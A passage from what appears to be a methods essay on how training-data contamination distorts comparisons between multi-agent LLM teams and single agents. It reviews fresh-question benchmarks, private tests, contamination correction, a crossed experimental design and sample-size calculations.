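The team with examples did slightly better than AutoGluon on the old tables but much worse than it on the new ones. AutoGluon has no memory of published tables, so its small decline is a rough measure of how much harder the new tables are. Subtracting that from the team's decline leaves about 0.10, some of which is probably inflation in the team's score on the old tables.

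One result on the old tables is especially suspicious. The task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The team reached an AUC of 0.985 after seeing only a handful of examples, while AutoGluon reached 0.909 with all the training rows.

The team's decline may have causes other than memorised rows. A language model can use general knowledge, such as the fact that women on the Titanic were more likely to survive, and that knowledge may be less useful for predicting how AI tools affect students' grades. No system could predict that outcome, and even AutoGluon did slightly worse than guessing. Without the table on students' grades, AutoGluon's average on the new tables rises to 0.953 and the team's to 0.855. AutoGluon then scores higher on the new tables than on the old ones, while the team still scores lower.

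So exposure probably inflated the team's scores as well. Comparisons with the two simpler methods conflict on whether it inflated a single agent's scores more. The team with examples beat TABLET by 0.087 on the old tables and by 0.162 on the new ones, as we would expect if contamination had favoured the single model. But the team's lead over TabLLM fell from 0.232 to 0.097.

Neither method is a good stand-in for a single chain of thought. TabLLM had special training that the team's model did not, so the two may have been trained on different tables. TabLLM's results for the diabetes and census tables are also doubtful, because they are identical in every column, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake.

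Sanatizadeh and colleagues ran a suitable baseline only on the new tables. They removed the first three agents and had the fourth predict from the raw data alone. The table compares this baseline with the team of agents, run without fetched examples, using averages over five runs.

| New table | One agent | Team without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Student depression | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.558 | 0.512 |
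| Employee satisfaction | 0.829 | 0.832 |
| Students' use of AI tools | 0.331 | 0.510 |
| Rental prices | 0.945 | 0.934 |
| Intensive-care admission | 0.751 | 0.714 |

The team's average is higher, 0.720 compared with 0.702, but only because of the table about AI tools, where the team was close to guessing and the single agent did worse. On the other five tables, the single agent averages 0.776 and the team 0.763. The extra agents therefore gave no reliable improvement on tables that were supposed to be new to the model. If the single agent is equally strong on the old tables, contamination isn't needed to explain its strength there.

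Fetching similar rows helped much more, for example raising the AUC for rental prices from 0.934 to 0.991. That isn't clear evidence for teamwork, because the rows contain information that the single agent never received but could have been given in its prompt.

Some of the tables may also be older than claimed. According to the paper, all six appeared after September 2024, but its reference list dates the two depression tables to 2023. Three of the others come from private sources, so GPT-4o is much less likely to have been trained on them. On those three (employee satisfaction, rental prices and intensive-care admission), the single agent averages 0.842 and the team 0.827, which leads to the same conclusion.

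The single agent's score on the five old tables is missing. Contamination would be a good explanation for part of its strength only if the team trailed it by clearly more on those tables than on the new ones. The old tables have only about 850 test rows in total, and the full team cost about 1.6 cents per prediction, so five runs of the single agent would probably cost less than $70.

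## Which evaluation designs reduce the effect?

Running the missing single-agent baseline would complete the comparison on those tables, but the old and new tables would still differ in subject and difficulty as well as exposure. Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain questions that a model can't have memorised, or to correct scores after a leak. None of these methods alone can show whether exposure helps a single agent more than a team, because that still requires a crossed design.

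### Questions newer than the model

The most direct way to avoid a leak is to use questions written after the model's training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* records the contest date of every problem, so the evaluator can count only problems from after the model's cutoff, or from after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. Of the 511 problems in the May 2024 version, 349 dated from September 2023 or later. *LiveCodeBench* also uses the contest websites' difficulty ratings to leave out the hardest problems and label the rest as easy, medium or hard.

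Other benchmarks keep replacing their questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) bases its 1,000 questions on recent competitions, news articles, research papers and datasets. Each update replaces about a sixth of them, so the whole set is replaced in roughly six months. The newest questions stay private for a month. *LiveMathematicianBench* (2026) does the same for research-level mathematics, with new multiple-choice questions from recent papers every month.

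Testing a model only on problems published after its training data ends prevents it from memorising the exact questions in training, but later models may have trained on them. The sixth version of *LiveCodeBench* has 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), so none is certain to be new to a model whose training data ends after that. When *CurveShift* (2026) kept only results on problems newer than the model, about 15% of the data remained. Benchmarks also become too easy. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs *LiveCodeBench* on new models because scores have saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 was in first place in September 2026 with 90.52%.

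Questions described as recent can also be older than the model. LiveBench's first competition questions were up to 11 months old, and one of its programming tasks used solutions from a public code repository.

New questions may also be harder or easier than old ones. White and colleagues choose which LiveBench tasks to replace partly by how easy they have become, so the benchmark gets harder by design. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events after their cutoffs. None of the outcomes could have leaked, yet four of the models did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, so events soon afterwards are easier for them to predict. A decline in scores on newer questions is therefore not enough to show contamination.

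Steady accuracy across release years also doesn't show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *InteractBench* (2026) looked for a sharp drop in accuracy by year of release and found none in six model configurations. But the wording of the questions can hide such a drop, as it did with the rewritten LiveCodeBench problems. In another experiment in *Test of Time*, o4-mini wrote 1,643 questions from dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models averaged about two points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When the models instead filled in missing words in abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points in one set of papers and by 3.5 to 5.3 in another. Anyone comparing old and new questions therefore has to write both sets in the same way.

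### Private tests

A test can also stay clean if its questions are never published online. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes a system called TRUCE, in which the owner of the questions either hosts the model or runs the test in a secure computing environment. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and companies are reluctant to hand over the weights of a commercial model.

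If the owner instead sends the questions through the company's public interface, the company receives all of them. A debate exposes more, because it sends each question several times along with the agents' attempted solutions. Even a private question may closely resemble material in the training data if it was adapted from an old textbook.

### Altered copies of known questions

Changing the numbers in a familiar problem, as GSM-Symbolic does, makes the memorised answer wrong. Changing only the wording is less reliable, since most of the associations in Singh's experiment remained after paraphrasing.

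Hiding names can work better when the name triggers recall. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a share-trading test from Chinese market data that can replace company codes, dates or both with aliases while leaving prices and calculated indicators unchanged. When a model was given the real codes, it described one company as a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more, although its data contained only prices and trading volumes. With the codes hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

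They also tested whether models could identify the companies behind the aliases. Ten models tried to identify 200 combinations of a share and a date from the masked data. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

Removing company names and dates gives each case a seen and an unseen version with the same underlying data, which is close to what a crossed design needs. But a company's name also conveys legitimate knowledge, such as its industry, so a difference between the two versions doesn't reflect memorisation alone. The effect on returns was small. When one model could look up market data with tools, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. The experiment tested only single agents.

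Some researchers try to suppress memorised text by changing how the model generates its answer, while leaving the question unchanged. They usually judge success by whether the average score returns to that of a clean model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) objects that errors on individual questions can cancel out. If a model still recites ten answers it couldn't have worked out, but now fails ten questions it could have solved, its average looks fully corrected. A question-by-question measure showed that earlier methods had restored much less of the models' original ability than the averages suggested. There is no reason to expect such errors to be the same for a single agent and a team.

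### Problems from a generator

A program can produce new problems and calculate their answers, as Jwalapuram and colleagues' program did for share trading. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) recommends problems that are hard to solve, easy to check and adjustable in difficulty. LiveBench's zebra puzzles are an example. A typical puzzle lists clues about people standing in a line, such as "the person that likes garlic is on the far left", and asks for one person's hobby. Adding people or attributes makes the puzzle harder. Two sets generated with the same settings are equally difficult on average, which is hard to achieve with questions from different years.

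Generated problems are narrow, so a model can train on thousands of puzzles from the same generator and learn a routine for them, much as Olmo 3 improved on ZebraLogic puzzles it hadn't seen. Results on puzzles also may not apply to medicine or law.

Abram suggests some less uniform tasks for scientific systems. One is to change an assumption in a known problem so that the published solution no longer applies. Another is to ask for the steps that a paper leaves out, which may not be written down anywhere. The second task is harder to score, because some papers contain errors and a system that gets the right result would then lose marks. Systems that use tools pose a further problem because they can find public solutions during the test, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents.

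### A test that models can take but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing a question in a form that a model can answer but can't train on. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every fragment, called keys and values, and stores them in a cache. To start writing an answer, the model needs only this cache and one more list of numbers for the last fragment. Training requires the text itself, because the model learns by predicting each fragment and comparing its prediction with the real one. For a question of t fragments, the benchmark would therefore release

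(K<sub>1:t</sub> and V<sub>1:t</sub> for every layer, h<sub>t</sub>, Y)

where K and V are the keys and values, h<sub>t</sub> is the extra list from the next-to-last layer, and Y is the correct answer in plain text.

Each model uses different internal numbers, so evaluators would have to translate a reference model's cache for the model they want to test. The paper cites earlier work on connecting the layers of different models as a sign that this is feasible. Storage is a smaller obstacle. The cache for 100,000 fragments takes about 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, but discarding most of the entries could reduce that to 350 megabytes.

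The questions probably would not stay secret. Attackers have already recovered text from such caches, though this is harder with the newer attention designs that many current models use. It would be simpler to ask the model to repeat the question. If the format works, the model responds as though it had read the question, so it should be able to repeat it. Agents in a debate often restate the question without being asked.

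Teams using this format would also have to put each agent's role prompt after the question, because the keys and values of each fragment depend on all the text before it. According to the paper, the format is a poor fit for conversations and for tasks that change as an agent acts.

### Planting known items to correct the score

Correction means estimating what a model would have scored if some of the questions had not leaked. Subtracting a fixed number of points won't work because the effect of contamination varies too much. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive contamination raised accuracy by less than 5 points in some cases and by more than 50 in others.

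Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately plant some test items in the training data a known number of times and keep others out. By comparing the model's behaviour on the two groups, a developer can estimate how likely it is that any other item leaked. The corrected score is

(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [c<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub> + (1 − c<sub>i</sub>)y<sub>i</sub>]

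Here n is the number of questions, y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 otherwise, c<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the question leaked, and q<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. For example, if the model gets a question right, c<sub>i</sub> is 0.8 and q<sub>i</sub> is 0.4, the question contributes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 instead of a full point.

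Wei and colleagues estimated c<sub>i</sub> from Min-K%++ scores and q<sub>i</sub> from another model's confidence in the correct answer. A simpler method ignores q<sub>i</sub> and weights each question in proportion to 1 − c<sub>i</sub>, so that questions that probably leaked count for less.

The test of both methods used the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained identically, except that one model in each pair was also trained on test items from five benchmarks. The clean model's score was treated as the correct value. In each of 1,000 simulated tests, 30% of the 500 questions were contaminated. The table shows the root-mean-square error on MMLU in percentage points.

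| Contaminated questions | No correction | Likely leaks count less | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, seen 64 or 256 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, seen 64 or 256 times | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works very well when contamination is heavy but random. It does badly when the leaked questions are mostly easy or mostly hard, because the estimates of q<sub>i</sub> are then too low or too high. Giving less weight to questions that were probably leaked also fails when the leaked questions are mostly hard, because the questions that keep their weight are easier than the test as a whole.

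Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the leak probabilities, while estimating q<sub>i</sub> took several hundred. Developers may not have to plant every new benchmark, because leak probabilities calibrated on Wikipedia passages worked about as well on other tests. But the experiment covered only exact copies, and outsiders can't use the method without the developer's cooperation.

To correct a multi-agent gain, a researcher would need separate values of q<sub>i</sub> for the single agent and the team, because they solve different questions without help from memory. Even in the favourable case of heavy random contamination, each corrected score would have an error of about 1.8 points. If the two errors were independent, the gain would have an error of about 2.5 points, as large as many reported gains.

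### Tasks that give a team something to do

An uncontaminated test is of limited use for judging teamwork if the agents have nothing to tell one another. In an example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three agents each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results leaves the odds at 50–50, so the evidence is useful only when all three are combined.

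In his split-evidence experiment, the shared clues favoured a wrong candidate and the private clues favoured the right one. Debate succeeded in 18.2% of cases. In the main planned comparison, this was 7.3 points (95% interval 2.4 to 12.2) above the estimate for votes among agents that had the same partial evidence but didn't communicate. Many papers would report this result as successful teamwork.

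A placebo control, of the same kind as in his MMLU-Pro experiment, undercut this result. When the agents read messages about other cases, they chose the right candidate 24.8% of the time, more often than with the real messages.

The debate probably beat voting because almost any disturbance helped. Agents chose the wrong candidate in 78.7% of their opening answers. When the other four agents also named that candidate, an agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time in the real debate, but 63.0% of the time after irrelevant messages. With four candidates, agents that abandon a wrong answer and guess will approach 25% accuracy. The debate's lead over voting is therefore not evidence that the agents used one another's clues.

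The placebo was imperfect because it used 48% more tokens, and because the same four names appeared in every case, so an irrelevant message could still point to a candidate. A better version of the task might balance the shared clues so that agents without the private ones start near 25%, which would make any improvement easier to interpret.

Invented cases like these are useful for checking whether a team can pool evidence. If it can't, even when the task requires it, we don't need memorised answers to explain why it fails to beat a single chain of thought on GSM8K.

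Long material that divides into separate parts may suit a team of agents better. Suppose the question is which of ten companies increased its research spending fastest, and each company has a 100-page report. Ten agents can each read one report and pass on two spending figures, whereas a single agent that receives all 1,000 pages at once may miss a figure. This example resembles the financial tasks on which Kim and colleagues found their largest gain, but controlled evidence is scarce, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that his audit didn't test parallel tool use.

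The baselines for such a task should include a single agent that reads the reports one at a time and takes notes. Otherwise the team's advantage might come from dividing up the reading, which a single agent can also do. The reports should be invented or newer than the model, because the model may have learned the figures of real companies.

### The crossed design

Assigning exposure at random is the surest way to make the exposed and unexposed questions comparable. Researchers could write new problems, fine-tune an open model on a random half of them and test both systems on all of them. If they also train a second copy on the other half, as Singh did, every problem serves as its own control. Training on some of the problems can improve performance on the rest, as Spiesberger and colleagues found, so the problems should vary enough that training on one half doesn't help with the other.

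Using the Hubble models would save work because their developers randomly chose which test items to include in the training data and how often. However, the models used in the correction experiment have only 8 billion parameters, which may be too few for a productive discussion between agents.

With a commercial model, researchers have to rely on dates. They could compare contest problems from before and after the training cutoff, matched by source and difficulty rating. Control models can provide another check on difficulty. Matching by the tested model's own accuracy would undermine a measurement of contamination, because if memory has raised its score on the older problems, those that appear as difficult as the newer ones will actually be harder.

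The comparison needs two baselines, a single chain of thought and a vote with at least as much computation as the team. For the debate on Henry's problem with three agents and two rounds, this means 11 samples. All the systems should have the same tools and use the same temperature. The result is the difference between the two multi-agent gains, in the notation used for MacNet:

D = (T<sub>u</sub> − S<sub>u</sub>) − (T<sub>e</sub> − S<sub>e</sub>)

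Here is an invented example:

| | Exposed questions | Unexposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 78% | 61% |
| Team | 77% | 65% |
| Multi-agent gain | −1 | +4 |

D is 5 points. If the two sets are equally difficult, exposure raised the single agent's score by 17 points and the team's by 12, which hid a real benefit of teamwork. A D of zero would mean contamination hadn't distorted the comparison, and a negative D would mean it had favoured the team.

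Recalculating D with the vote as the baseline helps explain the result. If the team gains on the single answer but not on the vote when the questions are new, the change probably comes from combining several answers rather than from the discussion.

### How many questions it takes

Score each question +1 if only the team gets it right, −1 if only the single agent does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the multi-agent gain. If the two systems disagree on 20% of the questions, the scores have a variance of about 0.20. With n exposed and n unexposed questions, the standard error of D is

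√(0.20/n + 0.20/n) = √(0.40/n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 5 points,

n ≈ 2.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.40 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,250

so the experiment needs about 2,500 questions in total. If every question is its own control, about 1,250 will do, or fewer if the systems tend to differ on the same questions in both conditions. A debate with six calls per question and a vote over 11 samples would together take 42,500 calls for 2,500 questions, so finding enough suitable questions is likely to be the harder part.

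Popular benchmarks are much too small for this.

| Questions on each side | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | 32 points |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 13 points |
| 500 | 8 points |
| 1,250 | 5 points |

GPQA Diamond would also need a second set of 198 equally difficult questions that the model hasn't seen. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so it would take about 42 years to supply 1,250 new ones. GSM8K and GSM1k together come close to the required size, but they would suit only older models, because the best current ones solve nearly all such problems.

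Even 5 points would be a large difference. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* found that LiveCodeBench scores dropped at the cutoff by 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after subtracting the change in its control models. If exposure raised a single agent's score by 9 points, D would be 5 only if exposure raised the team's score by just 4. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about 5,000 questions on each side.

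The required sample size depends on how often the systems disagree. At 10% disagreement, about 630 questions on each side would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. Running each question several times also helps because it reduces disagreement from random sampling.

### A checklist for readers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has published a reporting card for multi-agent studies. It has fields for the type of baseline, six measures of the resources each system used, the remaining gain with its uncertainty, and how much searching it took to find the team design. In his simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, researchers who ignored that search would have wrongly reported a gain 24.6% of the time. The card has no separate field for contamination, so the following questions cover both contamination and baseline strength.

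- Does the single agent score about as well as the same model does elsewhere? A poor prompt or a strict answer format can create a gain.
- If the paper reports a gain, did the baseline use at least as many tokens as the team, including the messages that agents read? If it reports no gain, did the baseline use no more than the team?
- Did both systems have the same model, evidence and tools, including any program that checks answers?
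- When did the questions and answers become public, and when did the model's training data end? Could the systems look up answers during the test?
- Are there results for both systems on seen and unseen questions of similar difficulty? A drop in the single agent's score isn't enough.
- If the paper credits discussion, does the team beat a vote, irrelevant messages and random guessing?
- How many questions did the systems disagree on, and how wide is the interval around the gain?
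- How many team designs did the researchers try, and did they test the winner on questions they hadn't used to choose it?
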